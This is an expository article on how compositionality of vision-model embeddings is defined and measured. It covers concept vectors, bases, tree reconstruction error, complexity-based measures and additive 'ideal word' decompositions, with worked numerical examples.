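# Compositionality of Learned Visual Representations: Definitions and Tests

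## Concepts as vectors, and what a basis is

A vision model is compositional if its representations of the parts of a complex thing determine its representation of the whole. For example, its representations of "red" and "sphere" would determine its representation of "red sphere". These representations are vectors, lists of numbers that mark positions in a high-dimensional space, so the question is whether we can build the vector for "red sphere" from a vector for "red" and a vector for "sphere", much as we can build any vector in a space from a basis.

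The answer matters because training images cover only a small fraction of the combinations that occur in the world. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives the example that photographs often show a cat on top of a person but rarely a person on top of a cat. A model should recognise the person in both cases. The answer also matters to anyone who looks for concepts in a model's vectors to explain what the model does.

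### Encoders and embeddings

An encoder is a network that maps an image or a text to a vector, called its embedding. An embedding typically has several hundred coordinates, and individual coordinates may not mean anything. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine similarity.

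Three families of encoder recur in this literature. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder that share an embedding space and were trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs, which allows about a billion pairings of an image with a text. Training raises the cosine similarity of the true pairings and lowers that of all the others. The trained encoders can then classify images without further training. To tell cats from dogs, for example, the text encoder embeds "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the classifier picks the text whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity with the image's.

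SigLIP, introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), keeps CLIP's two-encoder design and changes only the training objective. It treats each image-text pairing as a separate yes-or-no problem, whereas CLIP compares the pairing with others in the batch. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds captioning and self-supervised objectives, so a result for SigLIP may not hold for SigLIP 2.

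DINO learns from images alone. It has no text encoder, so researchers can't embed the word "red" and have to derive the concept from images instead. Any compositional structure in CLIP might come from its training captions, which are already combinations of words. DINO is a useful comparison because any such structure it has must come from another source.

### The grid of colours and shapes

An attribute is a property, such as colour or shape, whose values exclude one another. A base concept is one value of one attribute ("red"), and a composite concept combines one value from each of several attributes ("red sphere"). Three colours and three shapes give six base concepts and nine composites. In the table below, the base concepts are the row and column headings, and the composites are the cells.

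| | sphere | cube | cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | red sphere | red cube | red cylinder |
| **green** | green sphere | green cube | green cylinder |
| **blue** | blue sphere | blue cube | blue cylinder |

With k attributes of n values each, there are nᵏ composites and n × k base concepts. Two colours and two shapes make four composites from four base concepts, so there is no saving. Three colours and three shapes make nine from six, three attributes of ten values make 1,000 from 30, and six such attributes make a million from 60. A model benefits from this difference only if a fixed rule, called a composition function, turns the vectors of the parts into the vector of the whole; otherwise each composite needs its own vector.

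The grid is a simplification. Uselis and colleagues, who define their "concept space" this way, acknowledge that a list of attribute values omits which attribute belongs to which object and how the objects are arranged in space. This omission matters little for pictures of a single object.

### Two ways to obtain a concept vector

The simplest way to find a vector for "red" is to average the embeddings of many images of red things of all shapes. Differences in shape tend to cancel, leaving what the red images share. Part of that is common to all images, red or not, so researchers often subtract the mean of the whole collection. If most of the red things are spheres, the average also contains part of the vector for "sphere".

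The other way is to train a linear readout, a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "red" when the total is high enough. The weights form a vector, which can be used as the vector for "red". In CLIP, the embedding of a text prompt can serve as ready-made weights.

These two vectors can point in quite different directions. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first averages 1 for red images and −1 for others, with a typical scatter of 0.5 around each average. The second tracks brightness, and because the red images in this collection are brighter, it also averages 1 and −1, but with a scatter of 5. The difference between the two averages is (2, 2), halfway between the axes. The best linear readout, if the scatter is bell-shaped and independent across the coordinates, weights the first coordinate a hundred times as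 heavily as the second. Both vectors are legitimate, but adding concepts together requires the average, because it describes where the red images lie, while the readout only separates them from the rest.

A working readout is therefore weak evidence about geometry. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) illustrate this with 46 vision encoders in *Do vision models know that three is three?*. They studied the change from two to three in four kinds of picture, including raised fingers and handwritten digits. Within each kind, they matched images of two with the most similar images of three and averaged the differences between the matched embeddings to get a direction. These directions beat a random baseline in every case when tested on pictures of the same kind, and in 46.9% of cases when tested on pictures of another kind. In one SigLIP model, the direction found from fingers had an average cosine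 of 0.86 with the change in other finger pictures and 0.30 with the change in handwritten digits. So the vector for a concept may depend on which images were used to compute it, and a study that averages over a narrow set may have found a direction more specific than the concept it is named after.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of this work builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks encode concepts as directions in their vector spaces. More exactly, changing one concept and nothing else (red to blue, say) should always move the embedding along the same line, though perhaps by different amounts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which this holds for all the features a network uses, from a weak version, in which it holds for some.

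The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in what they count as the same representation. Even the strong version settles little about how concepts combine. Knowing that "red" and "sphere" each have a direction does not determine where "red sphere" lies.

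### What a basis is

A set of vectors b₁, …, bₘ is a basis of a space if the vectors are linearly independent and span the space. They are linearly independent if c₁b₁ + … + cₘbₘ = 0 only when every number c is zero, so none of them is a combination of the others. They span the space if every vector in it is some combination of them. Every vector v in the space then has exactly one set of coordinates, the numbers c in v = c₁b₁ + … + cₘbₘ. At least one set exists because the basis vectors span the space. If there were two different sets, subtracting one expression for v from the other would give a combination equal to zero with a nonzero coefficient, which linear independence rules out.

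Six vectors cannot span a space of several hundred dimensions. The sensible question about the grid is whether they span the much smaller space that the nine composite embeddings occupy, and whether they do it without redundancy. For averages the answer to the latter is no, for a reason that has nothing to do with any model. If each of the nine composites counts equally, the three colour averages add up to three times the overall mean, and so do the three shape averages. Hence

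red + green + blue = sphere + cube + cylinder,

and the six vectors are dependent. The repair is easy. Keep the overall mean, subtract it from the averages, and retain two vectors for colour and two for shape, since the third in each case is minus the sum of the other two. The remaining five vectors can be independent. When someone likens concepts to basis vectors, it is worth checking which set of vectors they mean.

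Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, meaning they meet at a right angle. Non-zero vectors that are all orthogonal to one another are always independent, but independent vectors need not be orthogonal. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a basis of the plane but meet at 45 degrees. The vector (3, 2) has coordinates 1 and 2 in this basis, since (3, 2) = 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1). Its dot product with (1, 0) is 3 rather than 1, because the other basis vector contributes 2. In an orthogonal basis of unit vectors, the dot product with each basis vector equals the corresponding coordinate. In the grid, independence makes it possible in principle to recover colour and shape from a sum, and orthogonality also lets one measure colour without correcting for shape.

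Another reason some researchers expect concepts not to form a basis is that there are too many of them. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more concept directions than its space has dimensions by keeping them nearly orthogonal and using only a few at a time. Such a set can span the space but cannot be linearly independent, so a vector's coordinates are not unique unless one also requires most of them to be zero.

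### The principle of compositionality and the dispute over networks

The word "compositionality" comes from the study of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Structure is necessary because "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" use the same words but mean different things. According to the encyclopedia, the principle can also apply outside language, for example to road signs, as long as one can specify the constituents and the structure.

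The principle is too weak a test for embeddings. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) points out that it puts no restriction on the function from parts to whole. If we assign nine arbitrary vectors to the nine cells of the grid, colour and shape still determine the vector through a lookup table, so the principle holds. It would also hold for idioms such as "kicked the bucket", which are generally considered exceptions. A useful definition has to restrict this function, for instance to addition, and should preferably allow for degrees of compositionality.

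The dispute over whether neural networks can be compositional in any interesting sense dates back to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks fail as theories of the mind. Their main evidence was systematicity, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Likewise, they expected that an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn the reverse. A symbol system explains this because both thoughts contain the same parts, and its expression "A&B" literally contains the expression "A". In a network as they described it, a unit labelled "A&B" may switch on a unit labelled "A" but does not contain it, and nothing prevents a network from being able to represent one thought but not the reverse. They granted that a network could implement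 a symbol system, but denied that networks could explain systematicity without doing so.

Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* gives the best-known answer. It uses tensor products to encode each constituent together with its role, as a pattern of activity spread over many units. Each constituent can be recovered if the role vectors are linearly independent, and recovery is simpler if they are orthogonal.

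Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, note that Smolensky accepted part of the criticism, since it takes considerable ingenuity to get a network to do what symbol systems do by default. They also tested a network that Lake and Baroni had trained in 2023 on many small artificial languages. The network was the basis of a prominent claim to have met the challenge, but it did poorly on rules only slightly outside its training range and made unsystematic errors even inside it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also concludes that human-like compositionality is still missing. This evidence concerns language tasks and does not settle what a vision encoder does with colour and shape, but the demand for an explanation carries over. If a model builds its nine vectors from shared parts, that explains why all nine cells are filled, which would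 be an accident if the vectors were unrelated.

### Disentanglement and compositional generalisation

Disentanglement is easy to confuse with compositionality. In its strict sense, disentanglement gives each attribute its own coordinates, so that colour affects some numbers in the embedding and shape affects others. Such an embedding is always the sum of a colour part and a shape part at right angles to each other, but an embedding can have this additive structure without being disentangled. For example, suppose the first coordinate encodes colour and the second encodes shape. Rotating the space by 45 degrees mixes colour and shape in both coordinates but preserves every sum and angle. Strict disentanglement therefore depends on the choice of axes, while additive compositional structure does not.

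A model shows compositional generalisation when it correctly recognises familiar base concepts in combinations absent from training. Elmoznino and colleagues give the example of recognising a cow on a beach after seeing cows and beaches only separately. Compositional structure in the model's vectors should help with this, but a model can have either one without the other. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) imagine a system whose representation is compositional, because it represents colour and shape separately and combines them by explicit rules. The system still mislabels a blue circle as "red circle" because it starts with a strong bias towards red.

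Correct answers can also mislead us about a network's representations. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) discuss SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. Other researchers have argued that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on SCAN without structured representations. Vegner and colleagues therefore want claims about systematic behaviour to be supported by examining the representations themselves.

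## Composition as a structure-preserving map

The most general mathematical definition of compositionality in this literature comes from algebra. An encoder f is compositional if there is a composition function, written *, for which

f(whole) = f(part a) * f(part b)

holds for every input that consists of parts. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism, or structure-preserving map. The logarithm is a familiar example, because log(ab) = log a + log b. One can multiply two numbers and take the logarithm, or take the two logarithms and add them, and the result is the same. On the grid, combining "red" with "sphere" and encoding the result must give the same vector as encoding each part and combining the two vectors, and the same rule * has to work in all nine cells.

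In *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, Andreas (2019) takes this definition from the logician Richard Montague's work on language and describes two obstacles to applying it to learned representations. First, the parts are hard to identify. A sentence comes divided into words, but there is no picture of "red" without a shape, so f(red) has no obvious value. Second, the equation either holds or fails, while a trained network may follow a rule with some noise and a few exceptions. Andreas therefore turns the definition into a graded measure, tree reconstruction error (TRE).

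### How tree reconstruction error works

TRE requires a known analysis of each input into parts, called its derivation. The derivation of a red sphere is the pair (red, sphere). The derivation of a scene with two objects is a tree, such as ((red, sphere), (blue, cube)), and the measure is named after these trees. The researcher must also choose a distance δ between representations, such as one minus the cosine similarity, and a composition function *.

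Each base concept then gets a vector η of unknown value, with as many coordinates as the embeddings. For any values of these vectors, one can predict the embedding of an input by looking up the vectors of its base concepts and combining them with *, working up the tree if there is one. Call this prediction f̂(d), where d is the derivation. An optimiser, usually gradient descent, looks for the vectors that bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual embeddings:

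η* = the η that minimises Σ δ(f(x), f̂(d)), summed over all inputs x.

An input's TRE is the distance that remains after this search, and the encoder's TRE is the average of these distances over all inputs.

Suppose that embeddings are single numbers and that a red sphere has the embedding 10, a red cube 6, a green sphere 4 and a green cube 4. With addition as the composition function, one best choice is red = 7, green = 3, sphere = 2 and cube = 0. The predictions are 9, 7, 5 and 3. Each is off by 1, so the TRE is 1. No choice does better on average, because changing red to green lowers the embedding by 6 for spheres and by 2 for cubes, while a sum must change both by the same amount.

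Andreas proves that TRE is zero for every input exactly when the homomorphism equation holds. He also proves that if no input has a TRE above ε, and distances satisfy some mild conditions, the distance between two embeddings is at most the number of edits that turn one derivation into the other, plus 2ε. For example, the derivations of a red sphere and a red cube differ by one edit, so their embeddings are at most 1 + 2ε apart. The bound is only an upper limit, so inputs with very different derivations may still have the same embedding.

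### Why the composition function needs limits

Andreas shows in his second remark about TRE that the error can always be reduced to zero if every input has its own derivation and any composition function is allowed. The proof uses a lookup table, which is also what makes the principle of compositionality too weak a test. In the example above, the table would list red * sphere as 10, red * cube as 6, green * sphere as 4 and green * cube as 4. The homomorphism definition therefore excludes no representation unless * is restricted.

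The condition that every input has its own derivation matters in practice. Two photographs of red spheres have the same derivation but usually different embeddings, and no function of the derivation can return both embeddings. But many studies first average the embeddings of all the images in a cell, which leaves one embedding per derivation, so the lookup table works again.

The choice of function for combining embeddings can greatly change the result. Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested several vision transformers, a common type of image encoder that processes an image as a sequence of patches, in *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations*. They split each image into a blurred version and three images of fine detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), which add up to the original exactly. They then encoded the four pieces separately,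 combined the embeddings, and passed the result to the model's own classifier. One model had 79.2% accuracy on the original images, 13% when the four embeddings were simply added, and 77.5% when they were added with learned weights.

One could describe the encoder as either not compositional or very nearly compositional, but the learned weights are evidence against the second description. The weights were 2.02 for the blurred image and −0.18, 0.43 and 0.18 for the details, so the combined embedding was mostly that of the blurred image, which may be enough on its own to recognise most objects. When Purushottamdas and colleagues split the images into seven pieces instead of four, accuracy with learned weights fell to 51%.

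A fairer way to choose the function is to penalise those that need many examples. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, did this for language models. They took 823,000 phrases from a collection of parsed English sentences and tried to predict each phrase's embedding from the embeddings of its two parts. Their candidates included the plain sum, either part alone, a weighted sum, a weighted sum plus a constant, and a small neural network. They compared how well each predicted unseen phrases after training on 0.005% to 100% of the training data. The weighted sum plus a constant did best for most of the models. Testing on unseen phrases also guards against choosing a lookup table, which has no entries for new pairs.

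### What Andreas found with TRE

Andreas's first experiment used images of coloured digits. A network saw two examples of a visual concept, such as "digit 8 on a black background", and had to decide whether a third image showed the same concept. The attributes that made up the concepts were digit, digit colour, background colour and stroke type. Andreas treated the vector the network computed from the two examples as its representation of the concept, and used addition as the composition function. The training set had 9,000 image triplets, and accuracy averaged 75.2% over ten runs.

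Andreas tracked TRE during training, along with the mutual information between inputs and representations, which measures how much a representation reveals about the input. Both started low, rose, and later fell together, with a correlation of r = 0.70 over the ten runs. Andreas considers this consistent with the idea that networks find compositional representations as they discard irrelevant information. But the correlation could also arise without compositionality. Both quantities are low at the start, he notes, because the representations hardly distinguish between inputs yet. Discarding information later in training may also make the representations more alike, and similar vectors are easy to reconstruct whether or not they are compositional.

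The second experiment compared TRE with human judgements of how far a phrase's meaning follows from its words. Andreas trained 100-dimensional embeddings for English words and two-word phrases on 250 million words of news text, then computed the TRE of each phrase under addition. People had given "graduate student" a high rating and "gravy train" a low one. Phrases with a higher TRE tended to have lower ratings, with a rank correlation of ρ = −0.34. "Application form" and "polo shirt" were among the phrases with the lowest error, and "lip service" and "nest egg" were among those with the highest.

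This is modest support, and word frequency may account for some of it. Liu and Neubig point out that the more frequent phrases in such sets of word pairs also tend to have higher ratings. They built a set in which each idiom had counterparts with the same grammatical structure and a similar frequency, and three people rated about 1,000 phrases. The correlation between these ratings and the models' compositionality scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.19 across four language models and two ways of extracting embeddings. The models and the composition function also differed from Andreas's, so frequency may not explain the whole drop.

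In the third experiment, the representations were messages from a speaker network to a listener network. The speaker received two objects, each with two attributes, and sent four symbols from an alphabet of 16. The listener had to name the attributes, and both networks were rewarded for correct answers. Because addition ignores order, Andreas used the composition function Aθ + Bθ′, where θ and θ′ are the vectors of the parts and the matrices A and B are learned along with the vectors. He trained 100 speaker-listener pairs from different starting points and withheld a third of the possible object pairs from training.

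Pairs with a lower TRE had a smaller gap between their rewards on familiar and withheld objects (r = 0.50), as expected if compositional messages help with new combinations. But they also earned less reward overall (r = 0.57 between TRE and reward). Andreas attributes this largely to trivial strategies, such as a speaker sending the same message whatever it sees. Such a pair has almost no gap because it does equally badly on familiar and withheld objects. Both correlations remained among the pairs that earned more than 0.5 on withheld objects (0.6 for the gap and 0.38 for reward), so trivial strategies do not fully explain them.

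A low TRE was also not necessary for handling new combinations. Andreas identified two languages with TREs of 4.30 and 2.96 whose pairs earned 0.61 and 0.59 on held-out objects.

### Encoders that pass by ignoring their input

An encoder that maps every image to the same vector v is the exact counterpart of the speaker with only one message. If every colour has the vector v and every shape has the zero vector, each sum is v. The TRE is then zero and the homomorphism equation holds perfectly, even though the encoder can't distinguish a red sphere from a blue cube. Such an encoder can pass any test that checks only whether wholes can be rebuilt from their parts.

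Milder versions of this problem are common in real encoders, even though they don't map everything to one point. Suppose each of the nine composite embeddings is the sum of a shared unit vector and an individual deviation of length 0.1 at right angles to it. The shared vector alone then has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with each embedding, so a reconstruction that contains no information about colour or shape would look almost perfect. Liu and Neubig faced this problem because the embeddings of language models tend to cluster in a narrow cone. They divided the prediction's distance from the true embedding by its distance from the embedding of a random phrase. Other corrections subtract the mean first, or divide the TRE by its value under random labels.

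These corrections don't help when an encoder discards only one attribute. Suppose an encoder maps each colour to a different vector, regardless of shape. If the shape vectors are set to zero, addition reconstructs all nine embeddings exactly. The reconstruction is still exact after subtracting the mean, and it would easily beat one with random labels. A reconstruction score therefore needs a second test, such as a linear readout for each attribute, to check that the embeddings distinguish the values of every attribute.

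### Compositional codes that simple measures miss

If a test allows too flexible a composition function, everything passes, but if the function is too rigid, a code with a good rule may fail. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) studied the second risk in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*. They call a code trivially compositional if the meaning of a complex message is just the overlap of the meanings of its parts. "Blue circle" works this way, since it applies to whatever is both blue and a circle. The meaning of "good cook" also depends on its parts, but by a more complicated rule, because a good cook need not be a good person.

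Nine hand-written codes describe objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes. One is trivially compositional, and six are compositional in more complicated ways, such as by using negation or word order. The other two have no compositional rule, and one of them gives each object an arbitrary message. One of the six complicated codes numbers the colours and shapes, then encodes colour − shape + 10 in the first symbol and colour + shape in the second, so colour 3 with shape 1 becomes 12 and 4. Neither symbol stands for a colour or a shape, but together they determine both. This resembles the embedding rotated by 45 degrees described earlier, in which every coordinate mixes colour and shape but adding a colour vector and a shape vector still gives the object's embedding.

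Korbak and colleagues scored the codes with seven measures, including topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects get similar messages. Only TRE, with the composition function that Andreas used for messages, rated all six complicated codes as highly compositional. The other measures gave low scores to at least some of them, and several could detect only simple cases such as negation. In TRE, plain addition worked about as well as the matrices. When the composition function was instead a small neural network with 50 hidden units, TRE's error was low even for the two codes without a rule, as Andreas's remark would suggest.

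These codes had a workable middle ground, but the researchers could recognise it only because they had written the codes and knew which ones should pass. Nobody knows in advance whether a trained vision encoder should pass.

### Compositionality as a short description

Elmoznino and colleagues allow any function, rather than fixing its form in advance, but penalize complexity. A lookup table is therefore permitted but incurs a large penalty.

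They use Kolmogorov complexity as their measure. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. A short program can output a million zeros, but the shortest program that outputs the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than the list itself.

Let Z be the table of embeddings that an encoder produces for a set of images. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for Z first writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each image and then translates the sentences into vectors. These sentences, W, need not be in any human language. They are whatever symbols give the shortest program. The compositionality of Z is

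C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = [K(p) + K(W|p) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f)] / [K(f) + K(Z|W, f)].

In this formula f is the function from sentences to vectors, not the encoder, and p is the probability distribution over sentences.

| Term | What it measures | On the grid of nine composites |
|---|---|---|
| K(p) | The rules of the language: its vocabulary and the probability of each sentence | A few bits for three colours and three shapes, all equally likely |
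| K(W\|p) | The sentences, one per image | About 3.2 bits per image, to name one cell of nine |
| K(f) | The function from sentences to vectors | Nine stored vectors if they are unrelated, five if they are sums |
| K(Z\|W, f) | Corrections where the predicted vectors are wrong | Zero if all images in a cell have the same embedding |

The numerator is large when the encoder can express many different things, and the denominator is small when a simple function accounts for them. The lowest possible score is 1. An encoder that maps everything to one vector, which TRE wrongly rates as perfectly compositional, gets this score because the sentences are empty and the numerator equals the denominator.

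To see how the measure treats the grid, suppose that a vector has 512 coordinates of 8 bits each, or 4,096 bits in all, that there are ten images of each composite on average, and that all images in a cell have the same embedding. If the embeddings are unrelated, f has to store one vector per composite. If they are sums, it needs the overall mean and, for each attribute, one vector fewer than the attribute has values. The formula then gives these scores:

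| Grid | Vectors stored, unrelated | C(Z), unrelated | Vectors stored, sums | C(Z), sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attributes of 3 values | 9 | 1.008 | 5 | 1.014 |
| 3 attributes of 10 values | 1,000 | 1.02 | 28 | 1.87 |
| 6 attributes of 10 values | 1,000,000 | 1.05 | 55 | 886 |

The ordering is right in every row, but the difference is negligible on the small grid because replacing nine vectors with five saves little. The measure separates the two cases clearly only when there are many more composites than base concepts.

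A similar gap exists for discrete codes. Nine two-symbol messages can be assigned to the nine composites in 9! = 362,880 ways, so specifying one assignment takes about 18 bits. Only 72 of these assignments use one symbol for colour and the other for shape, so specifying one of those takes about 6 bits. With three attributes of ten values each, an arbitrary assignment takes about 8,500 bits and a compositional one about 68. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves more generally that compositional one-to-one mappings have much lower upper bounds on their complexity than typical ones. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses a similar argument to justify training networks to produce compressible messages.

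The worked example also shows two weaknesses of the ratio. First, real images in the same cell have different embeddings, and the program has to correct for the differences. If each image on the largest grid needs 1,000 bits of correction, the score for sums falls from 886 to 1.020, close to the 1.014 for unrelated vectors, because the corrections appear in both the numerator and the denominator and are much larger than the other terms. The second weakness, which Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge, is that a smoothly varying representation will get a low score, because they define compositionality in terms of discrete parts.

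The other weakness is that the measure may give a misleading score to an encoder that ignores most attributes, although it deals with one that ignores them all. With the same ten million images and no corrections, an encoder that records only one of the six attributes combines nothing, yet it scores 812, close to the 886 for an encoder that records all six. The scores are close because the one-attribute encoder has a shorter list of vectors as well as shorter sentences. Corrections for each image would reduce this problem, since longer sentences would then count for more, but only by pushing both scores towards 1.

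### What researchers have done with the complexity measure

C(Z) can't be computed exactly, since no procedure finds the shortest program in general. Elmoznino and colleagues first tested it on synthetic representations they had generated, so they knew every term. The score fell, as it should, when a word's vector depended on neighbouring words and when they added more grammatical rules. Topographic similarity did worse in these tests, scoring highest when the vocabulary had only one word and so could express nothing.

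For networks, they used a variant in which the researcher supplies the sentences, such as colour and shape labels. They estimated K(Z|W) by revealing the examples one at a time. At each step, they retrained a network on the examples seen so far and counted the bits needed to correct its prediction of the next one. If the function from sentences to representations is simple, the network learns it early and the total number of bits is small.

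The researchers applied the measure to a communication game with 64 objects. Messages from ordinary training scored 1, meaning that their relation to the objects was arbitrary. Scores were higher when they periodically reset the networks and had them learn from the previous generation's messages, a procedure already known to favour compositional languages. The researchers also compared English image captions with machine translations into French, Spanish, German and Japanese, using embeddings from a multilingual model. The five languages had similar scores. But the researchers assumed that all five are equally expressive and used translations of the same captions, so the result is weak evidence about the languages themselves.

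None of these experiments estimates C(Z) for a trained encoder without supplied sentences. The researchers suggest doing so by training a second network to compress embeddings into symbols and then reconstruct them, but they expect the result to depend on many design choices. The theory has since appeared at a major machine learning conference as *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2025).

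In the latest version, *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much new structure appears when parts are considered together. Suppose two pieces of software each contain the same block of code once. Turning the block into a reusable function shortens neither piece alone but shortens the combined program. Their measure is K(m | mₐ, m_b), the number of bits needed to describe the best model m of the whole, given the best models mₐ and m_b of the parts. A model here is the reusable structure in an object, like the library of functions in a program. Two unrelated pieces score about zero, as do two pieces that need only the functions they already had.

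Strings of 128 symbols generated using an approximation of this measure had more deeply nested patterns than strings optimised for the amount of structure alone. This new definition needs no composition function, but it does need a way to divide the object into parts, and finding the right division remains an open problem. The experiments also concern strings and images themselves, not an encoder's embeddings of them.

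Studies of embeddings have mostly used simpler functions. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) places TRE in a large family of tests of whether representations are exactly or approximately the sums of their parts. Restricting the function to addition rules out the lookup table, and researchers can test for additivity on a finite set of embeddings without searching for the shortest program.

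## Composition as adding one vector per attribute

The simplest composition function is addition, and many tests of vision models assume it. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, call the embeddings of a grid decomposable if each base concept has a vector and every composite's embedding is the sum of the vectors of its base concepts:

u(z) = u(z₁) + … + u(zₖ).

Here z is a composite concept and z₁, …, zₖ are its values for the k attributes. For example, u(red sphere) = u(red) + u(sphere), and the same vector u(red) must also appear in the sums for the red cube and the red cylinder. In the conference version of the paper, Trager and colleagues use the term "linearly factored" for the same property.

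### The equal-shift test

We can also test for decomposability without using base-concept vectors. A grid of embeddings is decomposable exactly when changing red to blue shifts the embedding by the same vector for every shape, and likewise for every other change of value. If u(red sphere) and u(blue sphere) are both sums, subtracting one from the other cancels the sphere vector, so the difference depends only on the colors. Conversely, we can reach any cell from a fixed starting cell by changing one attribute at a time. If each change always causes the same shift, the final embedding is the starting embedding plus one shift per attribute, which is a sum of the required form.

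The embeddings of a decomposable grid are therefore the corners of a parallelogram when there are two colours and two shapes, and the corners of a triangular prism when there are two colours and three shapes. The test is stricter than the linear representation hypothesis, which fixes the direction of a shift but not its length.

If attribute i has nᵢ values, decomposable embeddings span at most 1 + Σ(nᵢ − 1) dimensions. This is also the number of vectors needed to store the sums in the complexity calculation above, and it equals 5 for the grid of three colours and three shapes. Nine unrelated vectors in a space of several hundred dimensions would almost certainly span nine dimensions, so the grid's embeddings are very unlikely to be decomposable by chance.

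### Centring and averaging

The vectors in the sum are not unique, because adding any vector t to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all nine sums the same. With a suitable t, u(red) could be any vector, so it has no meaning on its own.

Trager and colleagues remove this freedom by centring. They write each composite as

u(z) = u₀ + u(z₁) + … + u(zₖ)

and require the vectors of each attribute to sum to zero. Only one set of vectors then fits a decomposable grid. The shared vector u₀ is the mean of all the composites, and u(red) is the mean of the red composites minus u₀. Trager and colleagues call the centred vectors "ideal words". An ideal word is relative to its grid: "red" is the difference between red and the average of the colours in the grid, so adding purple to the grid changes the vector for red.

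Real embeddings are never exactly decomposable, but the same averages give the additive decomposition of a complete grid with the smallest sum of squared reconstruction errors. The residual is the difference between an actual embedding and its reconstruction. With averages, the residuals of all composites that share a base concept, such as red, sum to zero. If we move the vector for red by d, the total squared error changes by the number of red composites times the squared length of d, minus twice the dot product of d with the sum of their residuals. That sum is zero, so the error can only grow. The same cancellation occurs if we move several vectors at once.

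The additive model is familiar from analysis of variance. With addition and squared distance, Andreas's tree reconstruction error can be computed with simple averages instead of a search by gradient descent. Trager and colleagues also allow values to be weighted unequally, provided that each cell's weight is the product of the weights of its values. The result requires an embedding for every cell of the grid, which becomes a problem with photographs.

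### An example with four vectors

Suppose two colours and two shapes have these embeddings in the plane:

| Composite | Embedding | Reconstruction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | (2, 1) | (2, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| red sphere | (2, 3) | (2, 3.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| blue cube | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| blue sphere | (0, 5) | (0, 4.5) | (0, 0.5) |

The grid fails the equal-shift test, because changing a cube to a sphere adds (0, 2) if it is red and (0, 4) if it is blue. To find the best additive fit, we take the mean of all four embeddings, which is (1, 2.5). The two red embeddings average (2, 2), so the centred vector for red is (2, 2) − (1, 2.5) = (1, −0.5), and the vector for blue is (−1, 0.5). The same calculation gives (0, 1.5) for sphere and (0, −1.5) for cube. Adding the vectors for red and sphere to the mean gives (2, 3.5) for the red sphere, but its actual embedding is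 (2, 3).

Every residual has length 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1. The squared distances of the four embeddings from their mean are 3.25, 1.25, 3.25 and 7.25, which add up to 15. Therefore R² = 1 − 1/15 = 14/15, or about 0.93. Of that total, colour accounts for 5, shape for 9 and the residuals for 1. Unrelated vectors would also get a fairly high R² on a grid this small, so 0.93 is weaker evidence of additive structure here than it would be on a larger grid.

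The vectors for red and sphere have a dot product of −0.75 and meet at about 117 degrees. If we replaced the four embeddings with their reconstructions, R² would be 1 and the angle would stay the same. Additivity therefore does not require orthogonality, which some other definitions add as a condition.

### Are the parts a basis?

Under this definition, the base-concept vectors within each attribute sum to zero, so they are not a basis. In the example, the vector for blue is the negative of the vector for red.

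Each attribute has its own subspace, of at most nᵢ − 1 dimensions, and all the subspaces share u₀ as their origin. A composite uses exactly one vector from each attribute, always with a coefficient of 1, whereas coordinates in a basis can be any numbers. For example, u₀ + 2u(red) + u(sphere) is a valid vector, but it is not the embedding of any cell in the grid.

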